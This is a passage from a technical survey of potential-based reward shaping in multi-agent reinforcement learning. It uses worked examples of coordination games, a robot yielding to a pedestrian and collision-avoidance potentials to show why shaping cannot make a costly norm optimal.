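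| Plain bonuses | 25 | 35 | 14 | Mismatch |

The good and bad potentials give identical returns, yet the agents settled on different outcomes. After 2,000 episodes, the pair with the good potential was more likely to be matching than the unshaped pair ever became. The pair with the bad potential also learned faster than the unshaped pair, settling after 10,000 episodes instead of 29,000, but it settled on the worse equilibrium. It probably settled there because the bad potential adds 5 to the immediate reward for a mismatch and subtracts 10 from the immediate reward for a match. This makes the agents slow to learn to match, and in the meantime s₂ looks worse than the safe route.

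Only the pair with plain bonuses settled on the mismatch. The bonuses had changed the game by making the mismatch the most rewarding outcome for that pair. They were also larger than the potentials, which exaggerates the contrast. With plain bonuses of 5, 10 and 15, a match would have given a reward of 25 and a mismatch 20, so matching would still have been more rewarding.

The shaped agents' failure to settle on −10 is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't ensure that learners reach an equilibrium. A pair that has settled on the safe route may not be in equilibrium. If the second agent had learned to always choose a in s₂, the first could earn 10 by going there and choosing a too, but it may have stopped trying s₂ before finding that out.

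The result also depends on the potential at the end of an episode. Grześ considered the same game with episodes that stop at s₄, s₅ or s₆, where s₅ keeps a large potential M and every other state has 0. The mismatch then has a shaped return of M − 10. Once M is at least 20, neither agent gains by leaving the mismatch, so it becomes a new equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko's potential of 15 was too small to expose this problem. Even if their agents had kept this potential at the end of an episode, a mismatch would have had a shaped return of 0, below the 5 for a match and the 4 for the safe route.

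Devlin later reran the game with a safe payoff of 5 instead of 9, so entering s₂ was worthwhile if the probability of a match was only just above 0.75. Training lasted 500 episodes, with a high learning rate and exploration that faded quickly. The unshaped agents now reached the best equilibrium in less than 10% of runs, although the payoffs favoured it more than before.

The bad potential, which had prevented every pair from matching in 2011, now produced better average results than the good one. Devlin attributes this to the bad potential drawing the agents into s₂, where they had more chances to discover that matching is rewarded. A potential that favoured the safe route led every pair to take it. He also tried potentials that changed at random throughout training, and agents trained with them found the best equilibrium more often than unshaped agents. No pair in any of these runs settled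 on the mismatch.

A designer therefore can't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach from which state a potential favours. With the same bad potential, agents avoided s₂ under one set of payoffs and training conditions but learned to coordinate there under another.

### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) had earlier used shaping to lead another learner towards cooperation. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so there is no other equilibrium for shaping to lead the players to. Repeated play has more equilibria because players can respond to earlier rounds. In the experiment, two players remembered only the previous round. Each received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received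 4 and the cooperator 0.

The team checked all sixteen deterministic strategies with this memory and found three that are a best response to themselves after every possible previous round. Of these, *Pavlov* had the highest average reward. It cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. The team used Pavlov's values as the potential.

Ignoring exploration, we can calculate those values with their discount factor of 0.9. After a round in which the players agreed, two Pavlov players cooperate forever, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. After a round in which they disagreed, both defect once and then cooperate, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. A player who defects from mutual cooperation gets 4 now and a value of 28 from the next round on, for a total of 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, which is less than the 30 from cooperating. If the temptation to defect were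 5 instead of 4, the total would be 30.2, and defecting would be better than following Pavlov.

Babes and colleagues paired a shaped Q-learner with an ordinary one for 40,000 rounds, repeated this 1,000 times, and averaged the shaped learner's rewards over the last 5,000 rounds of each run. At the 25th percentile, the shaped learner earned 2.25 per round, compared with 1.51 for an unshaped learner in its place. In typical runs, they earned almost the same, 2.79 and 2.78. Shaping mainly reduced the number of runs in which cooperation failed, even though the other learner received no shaping.

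Shaping did not make the learner generally cooperative. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the shaped learner learned to defect and earned 3.96 per round, exactly as the unshaped learner did. Defecting is the best response to that opponent, and shaping does not change which response is best.

The advantage disappeared if the opponent learned too slowly, because the shaped learner then adapted to the opponent instead of leading it. Some of the benefit may also have come from high starting values, which encourage exploration, rather than from Pavlov's ranking of the states. The unshaped learner's estimates started at zero, and the study didn't test a learner with the same high potential, say 30, in every state.

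### Learners that adjust their policies directly

Many current algorithms use a *policy gradient*, changing the policy in small steps in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. Subtracting a constant from the return doesn't change that direction, so an agent that followed the exact gradient would take the same steps with potential-based shaping as without it. A group of such agents starting from the same policies would reach the same equilibrium either way. In practice, agents estimate the gradient from sampled episodes, often using a *critic*, a learned estimate of the return to expect from each state. Shaping can affect the errors in these estimates, and through them the path the agents take.

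The starting policies matter a great deal for these learners. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that policy-gradient learners converge to a stable equilibrium if they start close enough to it. The paper studies how to enlarge the set of starting policies from which learners reach a chosen equilibrium. One of its games is the Stag Hunt, where both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly and defecting is safe.

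Pairs of agents trained with ordinary policy gradients reached mutual cooperation from 27.0% of a grid of 441 starting points, each a combination of the two players' initial probabilities of cooperating. The share rose to 42.6% when each agent's update also took into account how its own behaviour would affect what the other learned next. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation succeeded in 8% of runs with ordinary updates and in 32% to 37% with the versions that anticipated the other agent's learning.

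Shcherbinin and colleagues changed the learning rule instead of the rewards. Unlike potential-based shaping, their correction can pull the agents to a nearby point that is not an equilibrium of the original game, because it doesn't vanish at an equilibrium. They therefore phase it out once the agents are heading for the right equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, this did not lower the success rate, which was 42.5% when they phased the correction out and 41.25% when they kept it.

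The results with neural networks were much weaker. In a cooking game that requires coordination, agents that anticipated each other's learning had the best average score, but one run out of 25 produced most of it. The median score was zero for every method.

Without such help, noisy independent learners tend to select the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, the safer choice for a player unsure of what the other will do, even when another equilibrium gives everyone a higher reward (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). Learners can also fail to settle. When Abboud and Gal trained agents to navigate a grid without blocking each other, the policies and the learned reward sometimes reinforced each other's mistakes, and the agents moved back and forth in cycles. More exploration reduced the problem and made training more stable.

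## If shaping cannot change what is optimal, what can it align?

Potential-based shaping can lead agents to follow a norm if following it earns at least as much base reward as breaking it. If following the norm earns an agent less, no potential makes it worthwhile. An agent may still follow such a norm early in training, but it will drop the norm if it learns the task well enough.

### The argument

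The argument has three premises: potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal, no optimal policy follows the norm because breaking it yields more base reward, and the learner reaches an optimal policy of the shaped task. Together, they imply that the trained learner breaks the norm. With several agents, the same argument applies to equilibria instead of optimal policies.

Suppose a delivery robot meets a pedestrian in a narrow corridor. It can brush past and receive a reward of 10 immediately, or give way and receive the same reward one step later. With γ = 0.9, giving way has a return of 9, which is 1 less than brushing past.

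Suppose the designer gives the waiting state a potential of x and every other state a potential of 0. The robot receives 0.9x when it starts waiting and 10 − x when it moves on, so the return for giving way is

0.9x + 0.9(10 − x) = 9.

The x cancels, so waiting still earns 9. Brushing past still earns 10 because it never enters the waiting state. A potential on the starting state would lower both returns by the same amount. Brushing past is therefore better by 1 under every potential function, even one designed only to protect pedestrians.

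Unlike potential-based shaping, a plain penalty can change which course is optimal. If the robot loses c for brushing past, its return for doing so is 10 − c, so giving way is better when c exceeds 1. No potential can reproduce this penalty, because potential-based rewards must add up to the same total on both courses, and the penalty makes the totals differ by c.

The argument is valid, so anyone who expects shaping to instil a norm has to reject a premise. This is easy when the norm is a matter of competence. A robot that crashes loses base reward, so the optimal policy already avoids crashes, and shaping only helps the robot find that policy sooner. For other norms, a premise could fail in three ways. The norm may correspond to one of several equilibria or tied optimal policies, the learner may stop short of the optimum, or the shaping may not satisfy the conditions of the guarantee.

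### When the norm is one of several equilibria

The two robots are at the doorway again, but passing through now takes two steps. If one goes and the other waits, then on the next step the first robot through gets a reward of 10, the second gets 8, and the episode ends. If both go, they collide, each gets −10, and the episode ends. If both wait, nothing changes and they choose again.

With γ = 0.9, the robot that goes first gets a return of 9 and the other gets 7.2. As before, "A goes first" and "B goes first" are both equilibria, and the base reward gives no reason to choose one over the other.

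Suppose the designer wants B to go first and gives both robots a potential of 5 when B is in the doorway and 0 otherwise.

| | Shaped reward, step 1 | Shaped reward, step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes first: robot A | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| A goes first: robot B | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| B goes first: robot A | 4.5 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 7.2 |
| B goes first: robot B | 4.5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 9 |

The returns are the same as without shaping, but the rewards arrive earlier when B goes first. Suppose both robots are Q-learners whose estimates start at zero, and each new estimate completely replaces the old one. After they have tried each order once, B's estimate for going and A's estimate for waiting are both 4.5, while their estimates for the other order are still zero. If both now choose the action with the higher estimate, B goes first again, and the estimates rise to 9 and 7.2, the true returns. Neither robot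 can gain by changing only its own behaviour, so B keeps going first, even though the two orders are equally good and would have mirror-image estimates if the robots explored both fully.

The potential can also depend on facts that the base reward ignores. If the designer assigns the potential of 5 to states where the robot with the heavier load is in the doorway, the robots can learn to let that robot through first. The robot with the lighter load would get a higher return by going first if the other waited, but once it expects the other to go, waiting is its best response. So a rule that looks considerate can be a convention that no robot gains by breaking.

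This only shifts the odds. If the robots happen to let A go first twice before they try the other order, their estimates for letting A go first are already 9 and 7.2, and they may never switch. The game also has a third equilibrium, in which each robot goes with probability about 0.2 at every step. Each then expects a return of only about 5.2, and about one episode in nine ends in a collision. Shaping leaves this equilibrium in place too. In Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game, the same bad potential helped under some training conditions and did harm under others.

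*Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) lets a designer choose the added reward by solving an optimisation problem instead of fixing the shaping function in advance. The optimisation makes the group's outcome as efficient as possible while preserving the equilibria.

A head start can also wear off if the agents never stop experimenting. Garrido-Merchán measures how often two players in a Stag Hunt end up at the safer equilibrium, where both hunt hare. Each player gets 4 if they hunt the stag together, 3 for hunting hare and 1 for hunting the stag alone. They revise their choices one at a time, usually picking the better reply to the other's current choice, but noise sometimes causes a mistake. At a moderate level of noise, both hunt hare 85% of the time and both hunt the stag 12% of the time. As the noise approaches zero, the share of time both hunt hare approaches 100%.

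These long-run shares don't depend on where the players start. A potential doesn't change them either, because it only adds the same constant to all of a player's payoffs. Robots that revised their choices this way at the doorway would spend equal time on "A goes first" and "B goes first", whatever the potential. Shaping can establish a convention only if the agents settle into it and stop exploring before they drift out of it.

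A single agent has a similar freedom when two policies are both optimal. If passing a pedestrian on the left takes exactly as long as passing on the right, a potential can lead the robot to try the left first and stay with it. But if passing on the right is even one step shorter, keeping left earns less reward, and shaping cannot make it optimal.

### When the learner stops short

In the pedestrian task, giving way is never optimal, but a robot may do it for a while. If x = 12, starting to wait earns an immediate 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, more than the 10 for brushing past. One step later, the robot leaves the waiting state and receives 10 − 12 = −2.

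A Q-learning robot might start with estimates of 10.8 for waiting, 10 for brushing past, and zero for what follows once it is waiting. At each visit, it moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the new value. This robot gives way 15 times before its estimate for waiting drops below 10, and then it brushes past every time. A stronger potential makes the robot give way more times, but not in proportion. With x = 100 and an initial estimate of 90 for waiting, it gives way 62 times.

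The theorem permits this because, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* puts it, invariance is a "fixed-point statement" about the policy that learning converges to, not how quickly or by what path the learner gets there. If pedestrians appear in one episode in a hundred, those 15 encounters take about 1,500 episodes, and a designer who stops training sooner gets a considerate robot. Shaping can preserve a norm longest when the situation is rare and following the norm sacrifices little reward. But the robot would lose the norm if its training resumed or it kept learning after deployment.

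The early yielding is also weak evidence that the robot has learned anything about pedestrians. Suppose the designer assigns 12 to both the starting state and the waiting state, so that the potential favors neither. Brushing past now earns 10 − 12 = −2, and starting to wait earns 10.8 − 12 = −1.2. Waiting still looks better by 0.8, as before, because it delays the end of the episode, when the shaping term subtracts the potential.

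*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives how adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective without changing the preferences it encodes. The effect depends on the learner's initial values and the task's rewards. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a related finding for ε-greedy exploration, where the speed of learning depends on how optimistic the initial values are compared with the potential. Two designers could therefore encode the same norm with different constants and see opposite behaviour early in training.

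Some learners never go through a considerate phase. Shaping does not change the average update of a policy-gradient learner, although *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proved that it can make individual updates noisier. A robot that gives way with probability p has an expected return of 10 − p, so the average update lowers p from the start of training, whatever x is. A robot that judges each choice by the full return of the episode records 9 for waiting the first time it waits. Temporary yielding occurs only in learners that rely on their own unfinished estimates of what comes next, as Q-learning does.

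### When the shaping breaks the guarantee

Shaping can also make a norm optimal when it is not potential-based, sometimes without the designer noticing. *SAT-MARL* (2020), which trained agents to meet specifications, used a discount of 1 in the shaping formula, while the learners used 0.95 in most experiments. The paper acknowledges that this departs from the guarantee, but found the practical impact negligible in its own case and notes that the deep Q-learning methods it used had no optimality guarantee anyway.

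The same mismatch reverses the result in the pedestrian task. Without the discount in the shaping formula, a potential of 12 gives the robot a reward of 12 for starting to wait and −2 on the next step. The return for giving way is then 12 − 0.9 × 2 = 10.2, more than the 10 for not giving way. With a potential of x, the return for giving way is 9 + 0.1x, so giving way becomes optimal once x exceeds 10.

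Leaving a potential on a terminal state has a similar effect. If the episode ends with a potential of 2 after the robot gives way and 0 after it brushes past, the return for giving way rises by 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, to 10.62. A one-time bonus of more than 1 for stopping to wait would also be enough.

In all these cases, the robot gives way because the designer has changed the task. The outcome may be good, but the theorem no longer applies. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where giving each player the sum of both players' rewards makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. He allows that this may be the right engineering decision, but insists that designers report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it.

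### Which reward changes leave policies the same

Results on reward ambiguity show that no cleverer potential would succeed where x failed. Skalse and colleagues studied programs that infer a reward function from data such as an expert's behaviour. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and they cannot be told apart even with unlimited data.

The pedestrian task has this ambiguity. Someone who watches a fully trained robot brush past a pedestrian cannot tell whether the designer put a potential of 12 on waiting, a potential of −12, or none at all. The ambiguity is harmless if a program only has to reproduce the behaviour, but a designer who wants the potential to convey a value will find none of that value in the optimal behaviour.

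Skalse and colleagues characterised exactly which changes leave the whole set of optimal policies the same. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as an old reward R₁ if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a was optimal under R₁. Ψ acts as the value function of the new reward, and the designer may choose it freely. Actions that were suboptimal may fall short of it by any amount, but they must fall short.

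A penalty of 0.5 on brushing past meets this condition. If Ψ is 9.5 at the start and 10 in the waiting state, brushing past reaches exactly 9.5, while waiting reaches only 0.9 × 10 = 9. With a penalty of 1, both actions reach 9, so giving way satisfies the equality although it was not optimal before. With a larger penalty, giving way is the only optimal action. All potential-based rewards meet the condition, and any reward that makes giving way optimal violates it. Therefore, no potential can make giving way optimal in this task, however much it takes into account.

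*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extended the analysis from the optimal policies to the ranking of all policies. Two rewards rank every policy in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other using only potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and redistribution of reward among the possible next states without changing its average. For example, if a pedestrian is equally likely to step left or right, a reward of 1 in either case can be redistributed as 2 for a step left and 0 for a step right.

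Preserving the ranking of policies is a stronger property than preserving the optimum. Suppose the robot could also wait two steps, for a return of 8.1. A bonus that raised this return to 9.5 would leave brushing past optimal but rank the long wait above the short one. Potential-based shaping cannot make that change, so a designer cannot use it even to move the considerate policy from third place to second.

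The results also cover agents that make mistakes at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping does not change a *Boltzmann-rational* policy, which applies the softmax rule to the correct optimal values. In the table below, a robot with this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of that action's return.

| Change to the reward | Return for brushing past | Return for giving way | How often the noisy robot gives way |
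|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 27% |
| Potential of 12 on waiting | 10 | 9 | 27% |
| Potential of −12 on waiting | 10 | 9 | 27% |
| Penalty of 0.5 on brushing past | 9.5 | 9 | 38% |
| Penalty of 2 on brushing past | 8 | 9 | 73% |
| Potential of 12, discount left out | 10 | 10.2 | 55% |

A penalty makes the noisy robot more considerate even when it is too small to change the optimal policy, while a potential of any size does not. Shaping can therefore influence a learner that stops before its value estimates are correct, but not one that has learned the correct values and acts on them with some randomness.

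The same holds for measures of how well a reward represents what people want. Skalse and Abate define a family of distances between reward functions in which a small distance guarantees that optimising one reward does little harm as measured by the other. Two rewards are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies alike, so a shaped reward is at distance zero from the original. If some other reward represents what a designer truly wants, the triangle inequality implies that the shaped and original rewards are equally far from it.

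*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes an alignment score based on how a reward orders distributions of trajectories. Potential-based shaping preserves these orderings when the trajectories share the same distribution of starting states, so it leaves the score unchanged. The paper presents this invariance as an advantage, but it also means that adding a potential that encodes human common sense does not improve a reward's alignment by this measure.

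### Wrong potentials and wrong tasks

Invariance is valuable because common sense is hard to write down. Any attempt will contain mistakes, and the theorem guarantees that they don't change the optimal policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this guarantee to build its potential from small vision-language models, which compare pairs of images less accurately than large ones but need much less compute. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used such comparisons to learn the reward itself, so errors could lead the agent to learn the wrong task. When the comparisons are used only to build a potential, errors reduce the gain in learning speed but do not change which policy is best.

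Abboud and Gal likewise call reward shaping risky because it may alter the equilibria of a game. This is the right concern if the base reward expresses what people want. But if the base reward leaves out the pedestrian, potential-based shaping cannot make up for the omission by changing what is optimal. The theorem holds for every potential, correct or not, so a designer who relies on it to keep a model's errors from changing the optimum also keeps the model's corrections from doing so.

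Any method that ultimately evaluates policies by the original reward has the same limit, even if it abandons the potential-based form. Gupta and colleagues list several weaknesses of potentials and propose learning how to blend a designer's extra rewards with the original ones. But they judge each blend mainly by how well the resulting policy performs on the original reward, and their method can reduce the weight of a misleading extra reward to zero. In the pedestrian task, a penalty for brushing past would count as misleading because it lowers the original return from 10 to 9.

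The football teams of Ma and colleagues could be either case. If exploiting loopholes in the simulator is optimal, it stays optimal under potential-based shaping. A potential can then improve the teams' style only while they are still learning, or if a sensible style does equally well. But Ma and colleagues also report that their shaped teams won more often. This suggests that the unshaped teams had not found the best tactics, in which case some of their apparent lack of common sense was a lack of skill, which a potential is well suited to correct.

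A designer can test whether the norm is compatible with the task by training a second group of agents with a heavy penalty for breaking the norm, then comparing the two groups on the base reward alone. If the agents that follow the norm earn at least as much, the norm appears compatible, and a potential can promote it safely. If they earn less after thorough training, the difference estimates how much base reward agents lose by following the norm. The robot in the corridor loses 1, and only a change to the task's reward or rules can make up for that loss.

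## How are collision avoidance and yielding written as potential functions?

Designers turn a norm into a potential function by giving low scores to states that break the norm or come close to breaking it. The score can depend on distances for collision avoidance, and on who occupies the contested space for yielding. If a norm depends on earlier events, the state must also record those events. This method works poorly for crashes because a crash usually ends the episode, which cancels the penalties the agent received for approaching the hazard.

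### Scoring the risk of a collision

A simple score uses the distance d to the nearest other agent:

Φ(s) = −k · max(0, 1 − d/d₀),

where k sets the strength of the score and d₀ is the distance beyond which other agents stop mattering. With k = 10 and d₀ = 2 metres, a robot 1 metre from its neighbour has a potential of −5. It pays as it closes in and gets the payment back as it moves away.

This score ignores movement. Two robots driving side by side, 1 metre apart, are in little danger but have a potential of −5, while two robots 3 metres apart and racing towards each other have a potential of 0. Time to collision corrects this. If v is the speed at which the gap is closing, the time left is τ = d/v, and the potential becomes

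Φ(s) = −k · max(0, 1 − τ/τ₀).

With τ₀ = 4 seconds, the robots driving side by side score 0 because their gap isn't closing. If the other two approach each other at 3 metres per second, they are one second from colliding and score −7.5. But this formula also gives the best possible score, 0, to a robot standing one centimetre behind a person. A designer can use the lower of the two formulas' scores if the state includes velocities as well as positions.

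*Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Naeem and Haque, 2026) uses a potential based on a simulated drone's distance from obstacles. The drone's sensor sends nine rays across a 120-degree arc ahead, and the potential is proportional to the sum of the distances to whatever they hit. Obstacles beside and behind the drone therefore don't affect the potential. Adding the distances also lets open space in one direction offset danger in another. If one ray shortens by 10 units and the others lengthen by 12 in total, the potential rises even though the drone is approaching an obstacle.

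Naeem and Haque combined this potential with two others, one for the distance to the target and one for the drone's heading. In 1,000 test flights, the drone succeeded 96.2% of the time and took 267 steps on average, compared with 95.6% and 329 steps with a hand-designed reward from an earlier study. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the obstacle potential.

To keep the drone safe in more crowded spaces, Naeem and Haque used a separate filter that corrects its commands in flight. A version of the filter that only steered the drone towards a fixed target led to 24 collisions in 100 flights. Adding a hard limit on how the drone may approach obstacles reduced this to one.

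A potential cannot make an agent keep more distance than is optimal under its base reward. If the best route under that reward runs close to a pillar, it is still the best route after shaping.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to take a longer route when reaching past two pillars it could not sense. A penalty for contact alone is the same at every distance outside the pillar, so the arm learned to pass with a clearance of only 9.6 millimetres. Hao added a penalty for every step the arm spent within 80 millimetres of a pillar. The arm does not regain the lost reward when it moves away, so the penalty changes the optimal policy, as Hao intended. The clearance grew to 47.9 millimetres and the path became about 19% longer.

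The margin helped when Hao tested pillars thicker than those used in training. Over 30 training runs, the arm with the extra cost succeeded more than 88% of the time at every thickness, while the arm without it succeeded less than 10% of the time with the thickest pillars. Making the contact penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a margin in only one or two runs out of ten.

Other recent robot navigation work also tends to use shaping for progress and ordinary penalties for conduct. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) rewards robots for getting closer to a machine or drop-off area. It gives a large penalty when a collision begins and a smaller one for each step that contact lasts. *Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Exploration* (2026) subtracts 100 from a robot's reward when it collides and adds a penalty for any collision predicted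 within the next 15 steps, with larger penalties for sooner collisions. The penalty for predicted collisions uses the same information as a time-to-collision potential, but the robot never gets it back. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), a mobile robot receives potential-based rewards only for progress along a planned path, while its speed and deviations from the path have ordinary reward terms.

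A poorly balanced distance score can also make agents too timid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that combining shaped rewards with safety rewards can make a car keep following slower traffic. A potential would not make slow following optimal if it wasn't optimal before, but a car could still get stuck in that behavior during training.

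### Scoring who goes first

For yielding, the designer marks out the contested space, such as a doorway or the middle of a crossing, and decides who has priority. A potential for this norm is

Φ(s) = k if the agent with priority is in the space,
Φ(s) = −k if another agent is in the space while the agent with priority waits,
Φ(s) = 0 otherwise.

The earlier doorway example used only the first line, with k = 5. The formula works if priority depends on something in the current state, such as which robot has the heavier load or which car comes from the right.

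This potential depends only on occupancy, so it is the same for a robot that rushes up to the doorway and stops at the last moment as for one that slows down early and makes its intention clear. A robot that has broken down outside the door would also be treated as yielding.

A potential that favours waiting over passing through can cause deadlock. Suppose each robot has a potential of 10 outside the doorway and 0 inside it, with γ = 0.9. Staying outside gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, while going in gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. Early in training, both robots will tend to wait, and neither gets through. To avoid this, the potential has to favour one robot's passage over the other's.

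Researchers have used potentials for other purposes in multi-vehicle traffic. In *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), a vehicle's potential is higher the closer it is to its own desired speed and lane. This helps a vehicle pursue its own aims but does not specify which vehicle's aims come first. *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used a different kind of reward to teach cars the right of way. Each car received an image in which colours marked the vehicles it had to let pass and those that had to let it pass, and its reward at the end of the episode depended on these priorities.

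### Norms that need a memory

"Whoever arrived first goes first" cannot be a score on positions alone. Two robots waiting at a doorway look the same whichever came first. The designer has to add a memory m to the state, which records the first robot to arrive and resets once that robot has gone through. The potential is then

The potential Φ(s, m) is k if the robot recorded in m is in the doorway, and −k if the other robot is there while the recorded robot waits.

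The theorem still applies because the pair (s, m) is an ordinary state of a larger task. But the robots need to observe m, since otherwise they receive different rewards in situations they cannot tell apart. The rule also needs a way to settle ties.

Researchers often represent such a memory as an *automaton*, a small set of situations with rules for how events lead from one to another. In a traffic example from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a car on a priority road may drive straight through intersections, while a car on an ordinary road must stop at each one for exactly one unit of time. The car's position doesn't show whether it has already stopped, so the automaton has to record this. *Logic-based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for saying that something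 is "always" or "eventually" true. It converts these rules into an automaton and combines the automaton's states with those of the environment.

*Reward Machines* (2020) computes potentials from the automaton automatically. A *reward machine* is an automaton that also specifies the reward for each event. The method treats the machine as a small task of its own, calculates the value of each state, and uses the negative of that value as the potential. This sped up tabular Q-learning in two grid worlds but did not help in tasks with continuous states. In *RECREG* (2026), which uses automata that track safety rules, potentials calculated from shortest paths through the automaton made learning slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal policy, but a variant based on cycles worked well.

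Sensors may also misreport the events that the automaton tracks. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) handles this by averaging the potential over the agent's beliefs about the automaton's state. Suppose a robot is 70% sure that A arrived first. With k = 10, the state with A in the doorway has a potential of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and the state with B in the doorway has a potential of −4. The guidance weakens as the robot becomes less certain about who arrived first.

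Promises can be written as potentials too, but the shaping rewards add up to the same discounted total whether or not a robot keeps its word. Suppose an automaton enters the state "promise outstanding", with a potential of −10, when a robot signals that it will let another pass. With γ = 0.9, making the promise gives a shaping reward of −9. Keeping it on the next step gives 10, which is worth 9 after discounting. If the robot breaks its promise, the potential stays at −10 until the episode ends. The robot then receives the 10 anyway, and small rewards on the steps in between make up for the delay.

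### Why a crash can pay a bonus

The same refund causes trouble when a crash ends the episode. Since terminal states must have a potential of zero, the shaping reward for crashing from state s is

F(s, crash) = γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s),

which is positive if the potential near the hazard is negative. The stronger the warning next to the hazard, the larger the bonus for hitting it.

With the distance score above, a robot 0.4 metres from its neighbour has a potential of −8. Backing off to 0.8 metres, where the potential is −6, earns it 0.9 × (−6) + 8 = 2.6. Crashing earns it 8. Even if the base reward includes a penalty of 5 for crashing, the robot immediately earns 3, still more than it does by backing off.

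An earlier penalty cancels the bonus over the whole episode. If the robot came from open space, where the potential is 0, it received a shaping penalty of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for getting so close. The bonus of 8 arrives one step later, so it is discounted to 7.2. That leaves the base penalty of 5 for the crash, as there would be without shaping, and a robot that has learned the correct values will avoid crashing.

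A robot early in training hasn't learned those values. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values implies that a tabular learner shaped by this potential behaves as if it began with a value of −8 for being close to its neighbour and 0 for having crashed. It therefore starts out valuing a crash above staying close, and has to learn from experience that backing off is better.

*Reward Machines* describes the effect in a task where an agent must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. Breaking one ends the episode. The agent receives a shaping reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee and 1.0 for breaking one after. A designer cannot fix this by giving failure a lower potential than success, because the guarantee requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

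Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state discourages crashes, but it also discourages every other ending, including reaching the goal. If the designer adds 10, the potential becomes 2 at 0.4 metres and 4 at 0.8 metres. From 0.4 metres, crashing now gives a shaping reward of −2, before any crash penalty, and backing off to 0.8 metres gives 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6. But a robot that reaches its goal from open space, where the potential is now 10, receives −10 on the final step.

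Another option is to let the potential stay low after a crash. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, did this in a method that turns a ranked list of requirements into one potential. In one of their tasks, a car follows another around a track. It has two safety requirements, to avoid the walls and the leading car. Its target is to finish the lap, and it has four comfort requirements, which are to stay neither too close to the leader nor too far behind, steer gently and send smooth commands. The potential is

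Ψ = S₁ + S₂ + S₁S₂L + S₁S₂L(C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄),

where each S is 1 if the safety requirement holds and 0 if it doesn't, L is the fraction of the lap completed, and each C scores a comfort requirement from 0 to 1. The multiplication sets the priorities. Keeping a comfortable distance counts for nothing once the car has hit something, and it counts for more as the lap nears its end.

When the car is halfway round and has met every requirement, the potential is 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5. If the car then hits the leader, S₂ becomes 0 and the potential falls to 1. The car never recovers this loss of 3.5, because the formula treats terminal states like any other.

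This makes crashing unattractive, but it also breaks the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose a bold driving style finishes the lap 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, while a cautious one finishes 85% of the time and otherwise runs out of time after nine tenths of the lap. The base reward is 1 for finishing, so the bold style is better by 0.05. The final potential is up to 7 for a finished lap, up to 6.5 for a timeout, and 1 for a crash. With the highest of these potentials, no discounting, and the shared starting potential left out, the shaped returns are 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3 for the bold style and 0.85 × 8 + 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 7.8 for the cautious one. Shaping has reversed the ranking, though most people would probably agree with the new one. Berducci and colleagues' proof of the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero at the end of the episode.

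Berducci and colleagues found that their method learned faster than the alternatives on eight simulated tasks. The agents met comfort requirements that were compatible with safety and the target, and ignored those that conflicted with them. Policies trained this way also drove small real race cars. An earlier version, *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021), explains that the car following the leader has only recent laser readings, noisy speed estimates and its own past commands. During training, the simulator can still compute the potential from the exact distance between the two cars.

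### The lava experiments

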